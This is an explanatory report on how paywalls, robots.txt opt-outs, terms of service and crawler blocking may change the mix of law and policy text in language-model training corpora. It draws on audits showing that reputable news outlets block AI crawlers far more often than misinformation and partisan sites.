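# Whether paywalls and opt-outs skew what language models absorb about law and policy

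## How text about law and policy reaches a language model

A large language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that learned to write by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. Developers take most of this collection, called the corpus, from the public web. Much of the most careful writing on law and government is either missing from the public web or posted there with notices telling AI companies not to collect it. Many law journals and legal publishers charge for access. Newspapers often charge too, and many also refuse AI companies' crawlers, the programs that visit web pages and copy them. Think tanks, campaign groups and trade associations mostly publish their work for free because they want people to read it.

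A model trained on the text that remains after paywalls and opt-outs may learn a skewed picture of legal and political disputes, and may reproduce that skew for users who only wanted a summary. Judging this risk requires knowing how a document gets from a website into a model and where it can be blocked.

### Two texts on one bill

A hypothetical bill would bar a national regulator from issuing binding rules unless the legislature votes for each one. A law professor writes a forty-page article about the bill for a subscription-only law review. A newspaper publishes a short report on it that anyone can read for free, but the newspaper tells AI crawlers not to visit its site. It does this in its robots.txt file, which a site uses to tell named crawlers which pages they may visit.

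The first step is crawling. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has collected hundreds of billions of pages since 2008 with a crawler called CCBot. Large companies also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. CCBot copies only the title and abstract from the law review. It copies nothing from the newspaper, because the site's robots.txt file disallows it.

Developers then filter the raw crawl to remove duplicates, junk and personal details. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the websites behind three public corpora made this way: C4, from a crawl of April 2019; RefinedWeb, from crawls up to February 2023; and Dolma, from crawls between May 2020 and June 2023. They estimate that news sites supply 11.5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in C4 and 22.9% in Dolma. The error margins are wide and the crawl dates differ,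 but the choice of snapshots and filters may well greatly change news sites' share, whatever publishers do.

Sites began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers only from mid-2023, by which time the crawls behind all three corpora were finished or nearly so. If the imagined newspaper put up its notice in 2024, a report it ran in 2021 is probably in the old snapshots, and a developer who wants to respect the notice has to go back and delete it. Deleting all such pages produces a compliant corpus. *Apertus* (2025) describes how a team led by Antoine Bosselut, Imanol Schlag and Martin Jaggi did this for an openly documented model. They removed a site's pages from every past crawl if the site had blocked even one AI crawler on their list, and lost more text in English than in other languages.

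Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, comes next. The model predicts each token of the corpus in turn, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more likely. A single newspaper report has very little effect. The model mostly retains patterns, such as which arguments tend to follow a mention of the regulator and which side of a dispute usually gets the opening paragraph.

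After pretraining, a model can continue text but answers questions badly. Developers fix that in post-training, using a smaller set of examples and preferences, and they can also teach the model at this stage to present both sides of a contested bill. This makes it hard to tell which stage produced a political lean. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) compares the two stages in OLMo 3, a model with public training data. Every version leaned the same way and only the strength differed, which is some evidence that the direction was there before post-training. But pretrained-only models follow instructions poorly, and their stances are hard to detect. OLMo 3's pretrained version showed no statistically significant stance on two of the eight policy issues.

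Finally, a model may use retrieval, which means finding and reading documents while it answers. Retrieval has its own crawlers. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for pages needed to answer a user's request, and it warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User. A newspaper can block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. Site owners treat the two differently. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found GPTBot in 19.9% of the robots.txt files that give crawlers individual rules, and OAI-SearchBot in 4.9%. A model may therefore still quote a newspaper report it never trained on, so anyone studying the effects of training has to turn search off.

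Lawyers also distinguish training from retrieval. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice on a press publisher's claim. He set aside the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and concentrated on the articles its Gemini chatbot retrieves to answer users. That use may breach copyright rules, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, identifies two possible breaches: scraping past a paywall and giving answers that let readers skip the article. Rijo adds that facts stay free for anyone to use.

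### Where each barrier acts

Some paywalls limit what a crawler can collect because the server sends the full text only to subscribers. A crawler without an account gets just an abstract or a first paragraph. Other paywalls send the whole article and hide it with a script in the reader's browser, so a crawler that doesn't run the script collects the full text. Crawlers can therefore collect some pages that non-subscribers can't read, which is the reverse of the imagined newspaper report. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites with some form of paywall supply 4.1% of C4's tokens and 10.8% of Dolma's, though part of that is presumably text those sites offer for free.

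A copyright licence sets out what someone may lawfully do with a copy, but it doesn't block crawlers. It takes effect later, when a careful developer filters out text whose licence forbids the use, or much later in court. Open-access scholarship is free for anyone to read, but its licence can still forbid commercial reuse. EU law lets developers mine any text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations, as Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

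Terms of service are a contract in ordinary prose, so they can draw distinctions that robots.txt handles badly, such as welcoming search engines and academics while forbidding commercial AI. Longpre and colleagues observe that most crawlers ignore these terms, and that a site's terms often contradict its robots.txt file. The terms therefore matter, if at all, when a developer filters its data or a publisher sues. European courts have not settled whether a reservation of rights in prose counts as machine-readable. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that it may, but a higher court called the point disputed.

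A robots.txt file affects only crawling, and only by crawlers whose makers choose to obey it. For that reason, Judge Sidney Stein (2025) held in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the file does not control access under the US law against breaking digital locks. Three days earlier, he had compared it to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). In the EU, the same file may have legal force as a reservation of rights, though Lawenda notes an Amsterdam ruling that a file naming only certain AI crawlers was not enough.

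A site that blocks crawlers by name stays open to any crawler its owner has not heard of. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a single entry that refuses training by all participating companies at once (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). The arrangement is voluntary, and OpenAI promises it only for "the coming months" (*Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Search Engine World advises site owners to keep their GPTBot rule until then.

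An opt-out is any signal by which a site or rightholder refuses AI training. It is weak evidence of what an author wanted, because authors rarely write the robots.txt file that governs their articles. A law professor has no say in a law review's file, and the law review may not have much say either. Across five national groups of websites, Lawenda traced between 15% and 78% of opt-outs to the default settings of web platforms and hosting companies.

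Active blocking, the remaining barrier, works without the crawler's cooperation. In guidance for advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach, OpenAI lists the obstacles in the order a crawler meets them: robots.txt, protection services such as Cloudflare that return an error, and tests for a human visitor. Lawenda points out that a block inside such a service does not appear in the files that auditors collect. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the press industry's standards body, IPTC, also does not count firewall blocks, although IPTC recommends them to publishers. Published counts of refusals are therefore probably too low.

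### What an implicit view is

An implicit view on a governance question is a position that a model presents as the normal state of affairs without being asked for an opinion. Suppose a user wants two paragraphs of background on the imagined bill. One model first writes that legislatures hand technical rules to regulators because they lack the time and expertise, and that the bill would disrupt this arrangement. Another first writes that making law is the legislature's job, that regulators have drifted into it, and that the bill would restore the balance. Every sentence in both answers could be accurate, but the first answer implies that the bill's supporters have to justify their position, and the second implies that its opponents do.

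Suppose the professor's article contains the only good account of how the bill would void rules already in force. A model may leave that argument out of a summary because it never learned it or because it treats it as marginal. If the model can explain the argument when asked about it directly, the omission is a matter of emphasis. But missing knowledge can also slant a summary if there are enough gaps and they all fall on one side of a dispute, even when the model weighs what it has learned fairly.

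The opinion a model gives when asked is a poor guide to the view it expresses by default. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), all seven models in the main analysis shifted toward whatever political assumption the question contained, and changing a contested term was enough to make some of them switch sides. Users seldom ask for an opinion and instead ask for a piece of writing, so *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested writing tasks. Before the Swedish election of 2026, the study combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative), gave the resulting 24,717 prompts to each of six models, and examined which side the text took. It found no clear overall preference for a party; the lean depended on the issue and the task. It also cautions that a lean may come from safety policies, system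 instructions, training data or post-training. Even a well-measured implicit view therefore doesn't show that a paywall caused it.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that barriers skew what models absorb about law and policy has three links:

1. Barriers fall unequally across sources.
2. The mix of text in the corpus changes as a result.
3. The model's answers change as a result of that.

The claim fails if any one of them fails. Barriers change the mix of sources only if they block them unequally. If a source supplies a share *s* of everything published on a subject, and a fraction *r* of its text gets past the barriers, its share of the corpus is *s* × *r* / *R*, where *R* is the fraction of all the text that gets past. The source's share grows only if *r* is higher than *R*. Barriers that removed half of every source's text would leave a smaller corpus with the same mix.

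Unequal barriers may still leave the corpus unchanged, because crawlers can ignore them, developers can buy licences or use snapshots from before the opt-outs, and copies of a closed text can turn up elsewhere. Even if the corpus changes, the model's answers may not. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes a general tendency for models' behaviour to follow the make-up of their data, in both pretraining and later training. This makes an effect on answers plausible, but it doesn't establish how much the mix of legal writing must change before a model summarises a bill differently, or whether post-training would even out the difference.

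One predicted skew is toward open-access scholarship. If subscriptions keep law reviews out of training data, the academic writing that gets in is what authors, universities or funders made free. This matters for a model's views only if free articles differ from closed ones in field, country or argument. Another predicted skew is toward advocacy, because organisations that publish to persuade have little reason to charge readers or block crawlers. Longpre and colleagues expect crawls that respect robots.txt to shift away from news and forums and toward the websites of organisations and shops. But their category of organisations also includes companies, clubs and personal pages, so their forecast cannot show that advocacy's share will grow.

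Opt-outs on their own should shrink the press's share of the text a model learns from, because news publishers are among the heaviest blockers. By April 2024, nearly 45% of the news text on the largest sites in the *Consent in Crisis* audit was covered by a complete refusal in robots.txt. This complicates the remaining prediction, that models tilt toward the press. Newspapers report on research and judgments that most people never read in full, so a model might know the professor's argument mainly from coverage of it.

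Invented numbers make the conflict easier to see. Let 100 documents discuss the bill, let paywalls remove three quarters of the scholarship, and then let opt-outs remove three fifths of the press (ignoring newspapers' own paywalls):

| Source | Published | After paywalls | After paywalls and opt-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | 20 (20%) | 5 (6%) | 5 (9%) |
| Press | 50 (50%) | 50 (59%) | 20 (36%) |
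| Advocacy | 30 (30%) | 30 (35%) | 30 (55%) |

Paywalls increase the press's share of the text, but opt-outs then reduce it by more, while advocacy's share grows at both steps without any new publishing. With fewer opt-outs, the press would have ended with a larger share than it started with. Whether its share rises or falls overall therefore depends on which barrier removes more text, and only measurement can settle that. Opt-outs also vary among news sites. Lawenda cites a 2026 study by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. Counting the news tokens in a corpus that honors opt-outs would not reveal that difference.

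## What sites opt out, and how much training text they hold

The 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues is still the most detailed count of opt-outs among sources of training data. Its last observations date from April 2024, so it is now dated. But it weights each opt-out by the amount of text the site holds, while later studies mostly count websites. The weighting matters because one national newspaper can hold more text than thousands of small firms' home pages.

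### The 2024 audit

The auditors combined the lists of the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens to each of three public corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Because the lists overlap, this gave a "head" sample of about 3,950 domains. They then drew another 10,000 at random from the 10.1 million domains that all three corpora share, for a total of about 14,000. The random sample may lean toward better-known sites because a site had to appear in all three corpora to be included.

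The researchers used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to look up monthly copies of each domain's home page, robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. Annotators visited every site in the head sample and 2,000 of those in the random sample, and recorded each site's purpose and whether it had a paywall. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the terms of service by what they forbid. It was roughly 90% accurate on clauses about crawling and AI in a hand-checked sample of 100 sites.

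A token counts as restricted if its site's robots.txt completely blocks at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. By that measure, sites restricted about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. In the head sample, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The jump came directly after OpenAI introduced GPTBot and Google introduced Google-Extended, the names a site can use to refuse AI training by those companies.

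These percentages measure the share of text that sites have restricted. Nearly all of the refusals came after the crawls, so the restricted text is still in the published corpora. The audit is therefore strong evidence that restrictions are unevenly distributed, but it shows only what a corpus would lose if a developer honoured them.

That loss depends on who is crawling. A site counts as restricted even if it refuses only OpenAI, which sites refused far more than any other company. Among the largest C4 sites, refusals of OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, compared with 13.3% each for Common Crawl and Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI crawler and 4.1% for Meta's. All three audited corpora come from Common Crawl, so someone building a new one the same way in April 2024 would have lost about half as much of this text as the combined figure suggests.

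Terms of service restrict much more of the text than robots.txt does. About 45% of C4's tokens come from sites whose terms forbid crawling or AI use, give or take 15 points, and the estimates for RefinedWeb and Dolma are slightly above half. The figures differ partly because the robots.txt figure includes only complete bans on one of the seven organisations, while the terms figure includes general clauses against automated collection, which sites were writing long before chatbots existed. Clauses that mention generative AI spread only in 2024.

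The audit also reports outright mismatches, giving figures of 35.1% for sites whose terms prohibit crawling but that have no robots.txt file, and 20.3% for sites with a restrictive robots.txt file but no terms. These figures are hard to reconcile with its finding that almost every large C4 site had both documents by 2024, so they deserve less weight than the overall gap.

Later evidence suggests that most restrictive terms are general boilerplate. In October 2026 Lawenda searched the terms pages of sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for clauses against text and data mining or AI training. He estimates that 0.005% to 0.092% of sites have such clauses, depending on the country. Longpre and colleagues had found restrictive terms of some kind on 15.7% of their random sites. The samples differ in language and size, but probably not by enough to explain a more than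 hundredfold gap.

### Where law and policy text sits

Longpre and colleagues labelled sites by purpose, not subject, so their audit has no figure for law. It shows roughly how much text comes from the kinds of site that publish legal and political writing. In the table, the first three columns of figures are their estimates of each kind's share of tokens, and the last column lists the legal and policy text likely to fall under that kind. The shares do not add up to 100% because the table leaves out online shops, encyclopedias and social media, and a site can have more than one purpose.

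| Kind of site | C4 | RefinedWeb | Dolma | Likely law and policy text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.8% | Statutes, official reports, court decisions |
| Academic | 3.1% | 2.6% | 3.0% | Journal articles and abstracts |
| News and periodicals | 11.5% | 16.8% | 22.9% | Reporting and opinion |
| Organisation or personal | 48.5% | 57.3% | 46.3% | Think tanks, campaign groups, law firms |
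| Blogs | 23.2% | 16.3% | 20.1% | Commentary by lawyers and academics |
| Any site with a paywall | 4.1% | 4.9% | 10.8% | Newspapers, journals, legal publishers |

The margins of error are wide. For government sites in C4, the margin is as large as the estimate, so the true share could be anywhere from about zero to about 2%. The labels are also imprecise for borderline sites. The annotators' instructions gave justia.com, a private portal for American law, as an example of a government site.

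Government sites supply less than a tenth as much text as news sites, and academic sites supply between about an eighth and a quarter as much. A model's training data is therefore likely to contain far more writing about laws than text of the laws themselves, unless the developer adds legal collections from elsewhere.

Restrictions are more common on large, professional sites. Restrictive robots.txt files appear on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains and 3.4% of the random sample, and paywalls appear on 24.6% and 1.6%, respectively. Half of the largest domains are news sites, compared with 5.3% of the random sample.

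For the corpus as a whole, though, the possible shift is modest. If a developer deleted the 5.0% of C4's tokens that were restricted in April 2024, and none of them came from organisation or personal sites, those sites' share would rise from 48.5% to about 51%. The shift could be considerably larger within the much smaller body of text about law and policy, because news sites hold more of that text than online shops do and opt out more often. The audit did not measure that text separately.

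The paywall row can include text that was free to read, because the label describes a whole domain. Annotators could mark a site's content as fully paywalled, partly paywalled or free, and "partly" meant that a visitor could read several articles before being asked to subscribe. Such a site supplies its free articles in full. Even a fully paywalled site, a class for which the instructions name the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, may supply opening paragraphs, or whole articles if only a script hides them.

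Some of the sites counted as paywalled charge nothing, because the instructions also treated a required sign-up as a paywall. C4's pages date from April 2019, so a site that charged when the annotators visited may have been free when the crawler visited.

The 4% to 11% is therefore text from sites that restrict access to something, and much of that text is probably free to read. The figure doesn't measure how much closed writing is missing, because an audit of a corpus covers only the text that got into it. If a law review shows crawlers only its abstracts, the abstracts are counted but the full articles are not.

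### Forecasts and later counts

Longpre and colleagues also projected their monthly series a year ahead, using a standard statistical method that extends trends and seasonal cycles. They expected robots.txt to restrict another 2 to 4 percentage points of the three corpora by April 2025, for a total of roughly 7% to 11%, and another 7 to 11 points for the largest domains. They expected terms of service to restrict another 6 to 10 points of the whole corpora. These projections were bold because the steep rise they extended was less than a year old.

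The robots.txt forecast for whole corpora seems to have been about right. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages from Common Crawl, and removed documents from sites that disallowed AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. The filtering for *Apertus* also cut that corpus by 8%, from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens, and cut a multilingual corpus by about 4%, from 47 to 45 trillion.

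This check is rough because the list of crawlers was different and a corpus selected for educational pages may contain less news than C4 or Dolma. If it does, 8% would understate what C4 and Dolma lost. Neither project tested the forecast for terms of service.

The newest figures, from 2026, count sites, not tokens, so they can't extend the token series. They also vary greatly depending on which sites are chosen. IPTC finds that 49.1% of about 500 publishers block at least one AI crawler and 24.2% block more than twenty. They block CCBot most often (41.3%), ahead of GPTBot (38.1%).

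These numbers show little sign that the surge of 2023 and 2024 continued among publishers. Fletcher, of the Reuters Institute, had already found that 48% of top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers at the end of 2023, and Welsh found that more than 53% of 1,164 news publishers blocked GPTBot in mid-2024. The lower figure for 2026 doesn't show that blocking has declined either, because the sets of publishers were different.

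Few sites across the wider web opt out. Lawenda crawled every site that Common Crawl had recorded for his five countries and found an opt-out on 45,837 of the 3,445,751 he could reach. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites were 3.6 to 13 times as likely to opt out as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out.

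*State of Web Access 2026*, by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, reports that 12.7% of top sites block AI crawlers by name and another 27.2% block all bots with a wildcard rule. It concludes that nearly four in ten sites are closed to AI.

The second number looks doubtful, because adding blanket bans of that kind to Lawenda's count raises his highest national rate only from 3.82% to 4.03%. Zyte also finds no robots.txt file on 24.2% of its sites, whereas *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports one with at least one instruction on 94% of 12 million sites. Zyte may have counted failed requests or partial bans differently. The 12.7% is easier to believe, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar rate in 2025, with GPTBot fully blocked on 10.6% of the top million sites.

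Lists taken from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs, because a site that blocks CCBot rarely gets onto them. Slovakia publishes its full register of domains, so Lawenda could test this with a random sample of 10,000. In that sample 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Longpre and colleagues drew their samples from corpora built on Common Crawl, but those crawls mostly came before the blocking, so the problem should affect their samples less.

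### Who writes the refusal

These numbers may not reflect millions of individual decisions about AI, and Lawenda's study was designed to find out whose decisions they are. He sorted signals into three tiers by legal form. The top tier is a protocol made specifically to reserve rights over text and data mining, and it accounts for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any of the five countries. The middle tier holds other machine-readable signals, including robots.txt rules against AI crawlers and a newer line called a Content Signal, which states which uses are permitted (such as "ai-train=no") instead of naming a crawler. More than 93% of opt-outs in every country rely mainly on either those robots.txt rules or Content Signals. The bottom tier holds statements in ordinary prose with no machine-readable equivalent.

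He then compared each file with the templates that web platforms and hosting companies generate for their customers. Platform defaults account for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech list, 71% in the Slovak list, and 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The online-shop platform Shoptet produced most of the Czech and Slovak defaults. Archived copies show that its "ai-train=no" line appeared on 23 of 25 sampled shops between August and September 2026, which looks like a single software update. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%.

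Site owners rarely change their opt-out settings. On platforms that turn the opt-out on by default, 60% to 95% of sites have it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners have to turn it on themselves. Even among files that match no template and no other site, which look more like personal choices, 43% appeared on inspection to be machine-generated.

Default opt-outs matter less for law and policy text than the headline suggests, because the ones with the largest effect come from shop platforms, and shops publish little about legislation. The opt-outs that could skew a corpus on questions of government come from large, professionally run sites, where opting out is more likely to be a deliberate choice.

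Cloudflare's network sits between many websites and their visitors. According to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*, a new Cloudflare default dated 15 September 2026 blocks training crawlers on pages that carry advertisements, for newly added domains. Commercial news sites depend on advertising, while government departments and most think tanks do not, so the default would mainly affect the press. Established newspapers would not be affected unless they moved to a new domain or chose the setting themselves.

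A site can also fail to block the crawlers it means to refuse. Of the sites in the 2024 audit that refused at least one of the organisations, 91.5% refused OpenAI but only 52.2% refused Meta. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many administrators didn't know every crawler's name. About 4.5% of sites banned "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", names that Anthropic does not recognise, but did not block its real crawler.

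Public bodies also block text they did not mean to withhold. The post *prevent robots.txt entries from becoming law*, sent to an Internet Engineering Task Force mailing list, describes a robots.txt ban on public-domain material hosted by the Library of Congress. The ban was not library policy, yet by one person's recollection, a deputy librarian could not get anyone to remove it.

Owners may leave their sites open to AI crawlers without agreeing to training, because blocking crawlers can reduce traffic. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Other owners explicitly allow the crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that, in Cloudflare's data, more sites explicitly refuse GPTBot than any other AI crawler, and more explicitly allow it too.

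### What force an opt-out has

A robots.txt file can't technically block a crawler. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) tested which crawlers obey the file by logging visits to the researchers' own websites. Seven obeyed it, including GPTBot, CCBot, ClaudeBot and Meta's crawler. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it. Bytespider is the second most refused crawler in IPTC's count, so many publishers are using robots.txt to refuse a crawler that, at least in 2024, did not obey it.

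Crawlers that fetch pages for third-party AI assistants complied much less often. Of 23 such crawlers, 20 never requested robots.txt, and only one fetched and obeyed it. But these crawlers are used for live answers and matter little for training.

The result for the big training crawlers is reassuring but limited. It covers only crawlers that identified themselves, and logs don't show who sent an anonymous one. A crawler can also give a false name, so the wrong company may be blamed. The test also covers only the collection of text. Among Lawenda's sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, only 18% to 53%, depending on the country, also block Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. The rest remain open to Common Crawl, and their text stays out of a training corpus only if a developer filters it out later.

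*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a study of contract law, concludes that ignoring robots.txt is not clearly illegal in the United States. Terms of service might protect sites better. Reddit is suing Anthropic for allegedly scraping its site in breach of its terms, but the law firm FKKS notes that courts have been very sceptical of terms that a visitor never actively accepts. The firm thinks Reddit may fare better than most, since a sophisticated AI company that knew of the terms can hardly claim ignorance. According to Search Engine Journal, the publishers' trade association Digital Content Next told Common Crawl that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" and demanded that it delete members' articles.

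Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) stresses that whether a stated preference is binding depends on the legal setting. It is most likely to be binding in the EU, where a valid reservation removes a company's permission to mine the text. The company then needs a licence or some other legal ground.

The requirements for a valid opt-out vary by country, according to Lawenda's comparison of national laws. For online works, Germany recognises an opt-out only in machine-readable form, Poland also requires metadata, and the Slovak text sets no requirement of form. An opt-out written in ordinary prose could therefore be valid in Slovakia but not in Germany. The Budapest Court of Appeal has accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable opt-out, though in a case about a search engine. It is also unsettled whether a platform's default setting counts as the rightholder's own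 decision, and the validity of most opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists depends on this.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, was meant to make the treatment of opt-outs more predictable. Signatories to the voluntary code promise to run crawlers that follow robots.txt. But signing it does not amount to complying with EU copyright law, and publishers can still reserve their rights by other appropriate means, so a developer that follows robots.txt perfectly could still infringe the rights of a publisher that opted out in another valid way. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on which opt-out protocols developers should have to recognise, but it had published no list by October 2026. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 in a photographer's case against LAION, a non-profit that compiles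 AI training data, but had not ruled by October.

Longpre and colleagues worried that opt-outs aimed at companies would also shut out academic researchers. Open Future, commenting on their audit, expects less harm in Europe because neither contracts nor technical measures can override the EU's copyright exception for research. A university there may be free to mine newspaper reports that a company has to leave out, so two lawful corpora taken from the same web could contain different amounts of journalism.

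## How blocking by news and political sites changes the mix

Among news and political sites, mainstream newspapers block AI crawlers most often, while partisan outlets and sites that spread false stories mostly allow them. Several teams have measured this gap since 2025, and their evidence for it is strong. There is much less evidence that the gap has changed the mix of text in training data, and most of it comes from a single paper. None of these studies tested models' answers.

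### Turning blocking rates into shares

Suppose a type of source, *i*, supplies a share *p*ᵢ of a corpus, and its owners withdraw a fraction *b*ᵢ of that text. Its new share is:

*p*ᵢ(1 − *b*ᵢ) / Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *b*ⱼ)

The numerator is the text of type *i* that remains, and the denominator is all the text that remains. This is the earlier formula for a source's share, written in terms of losses, so again only unequal blocking changes the mix.

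Nobody knows the withdrawal rate for every kind of site, but the change in the ratio between two kinds depends only on the rates for those two. If reputable news outlets withdraw half of their text and unreliable ones withdraw nothing, the ratio of reputable to unreliable text halves, whatever else the corpus contains. A corpus that started with twenty reputable words for every unreliable one would still have ten for every one.

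### Which outlets refuse

The widest survey is *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, for which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected robots.txt files from the million most visited websites in September 2025. They also examined two sets of sites whose politics others had already scored. One was 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose reviewers grade outlets by hand for political bias and factual accuracy.

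The other set was about 15,200 domains with an audience score. Ronald Robertson and colleagues had produced the scores by linking half a million Twitter accounts to US voter registration records and comparing which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. A site scores −1 if only Democrats shared it, +1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if equal proportions of both did. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti call a site balanced if its score is within 0.5 of zero and hyperpartisan otherwise.

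| Basis of the classification | Group | Sites that block GPTBot |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC political rating | Neutral | 58.0% |
| | Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| | Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| MBFC factual rating | High | 55.4% |
| | Mixed | 8.4% |
| | Low | 3.7% |
| Audience score | Balanced | 18.5% |
| | Hyperpartisan left | 7.3% |
| | Hyperpartisan right | 7.0% |

Sites in the political middle block most often, whether sites are classified by MBFC's ratings or by their audiences' politics. By MBFC's ratings, left-leaning outlets block GPTBot almost five times as often as right-leaning ones, but sites with strongly left and strongly right audiences block it about equally often.

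One likely reason is that the audience scale extends well beyond news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for pairs of words that appear in the same sentence unusually often in hyperpartisan text. They found "Student" with "Yale", "Grants" with "NIH" (the US National Institutes of Health) and "Union" with "Workers" on the left, and "Jesus" with "God" and "Pro" with "Life" on the right. Much of this text seems to come from universities, unions, churches and campaign groups, so "hyperpartisan" is a misleadingly strong word for it.

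The gap is recent. In September 2022, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences and 3.0% of those with skewed audiences blocked Common Crawl's CCBot.

In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) used MBFC ratings to compare 3,369 reputable outlets with 710 misinformation sites. The reputable outlets had high marks for accuracy and credibility and at most a slight political lean, while the misinformation sites had low marks and a label such as "questionable source". The researchers searched the sites' robots.txt files for the names of 63 AI crawlers.

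Among sites with a valid file, the study found that 60.0% of reputable outlets and 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked at least one AI crawler. About a quarter of the misinformation sites had no valid file, so the rates among all working sites are roughly 58% and 7%. Reputable outlets named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, compared with fewer than one for misinformation sites.

Archived copies of the files show how the gap developed:

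| Date | Reputable, block GPTBot | Reputable, block CCBot | Misinformation, block GPTBot | Misinformation, block CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023 | 16.3% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Jan 2024 | 45.1% | 32.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| May 2024 | 52.8% | 40.6% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Sept 2024 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| Jan 2025 | 52.0% | 47.9% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

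Most of the increase in blocking took place in the last four months of 2023, when the share of reputable outlets that blocked at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to 50%. Blocking of GPTBot has barely changed since May 2024. Blocking of CCBot, which matters more for corpora made from Common Crawl, rose later and was still rising slowly in 2025. In September 2023 fewer than 5% of reputable outlets blocked CCBot, so opt-outs probably kept little of their work out of a Common Crawl snapshot from that month.

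At the May 2025 rates of blocking CCBot, the ratio of reputable to misinformation text would fall to about 53% of its earlier level. A corpus that started with twenty reputable tokens for every misinformation token would end up with about eleven.

The robots.txt files may exaggerate the difference in crawler access between reputable and misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also requested each site's home page under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see which servers blocked them. Servers blocked ClaudeBot at 24.8% of reputable outlets and 25.6% of misinformation sites, and Anthropic-AI at 18.0% and 10.2%. Some misinformation sites therefore block crawlers that their robots.txt files allow, perhaps because a hosting or security company does it for them. The test did not cover GPTBot or CCBot.

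*Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026), a larger study, found a similar gap in the files of 9,611 news and media publishers. Of those with high factual ratings, 47% restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those with low ratings. The study also compared how each publisher treated the training and search crawlers of the same company. High-rated publishers were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse training than search, while for low-rated publishers the difference was 4 points. The gap between high-rated and low-rated publishers is therefore wider for training than for search.

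Motive probably explains much of this. Like an advocacy group, a site that exists to spread a message has little reason to refuse crawlers. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Fast Company Middle East that he was not surprised misinformation sites would want crawlers to visit.

Some of the 2025 figures may already be out of date, particularly for right-leaning sites. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Dow Jones, the *Journal*'s publisher, began refusing all bots except those on an approved list. An analysis of 1,000 leading English-language publishers found that only about 2% now do the same, including Reuters, Bloomberg Law and several News Corp papers, such as *The Sun* and *The Australian*. But these publishers are large, and some are conservative.

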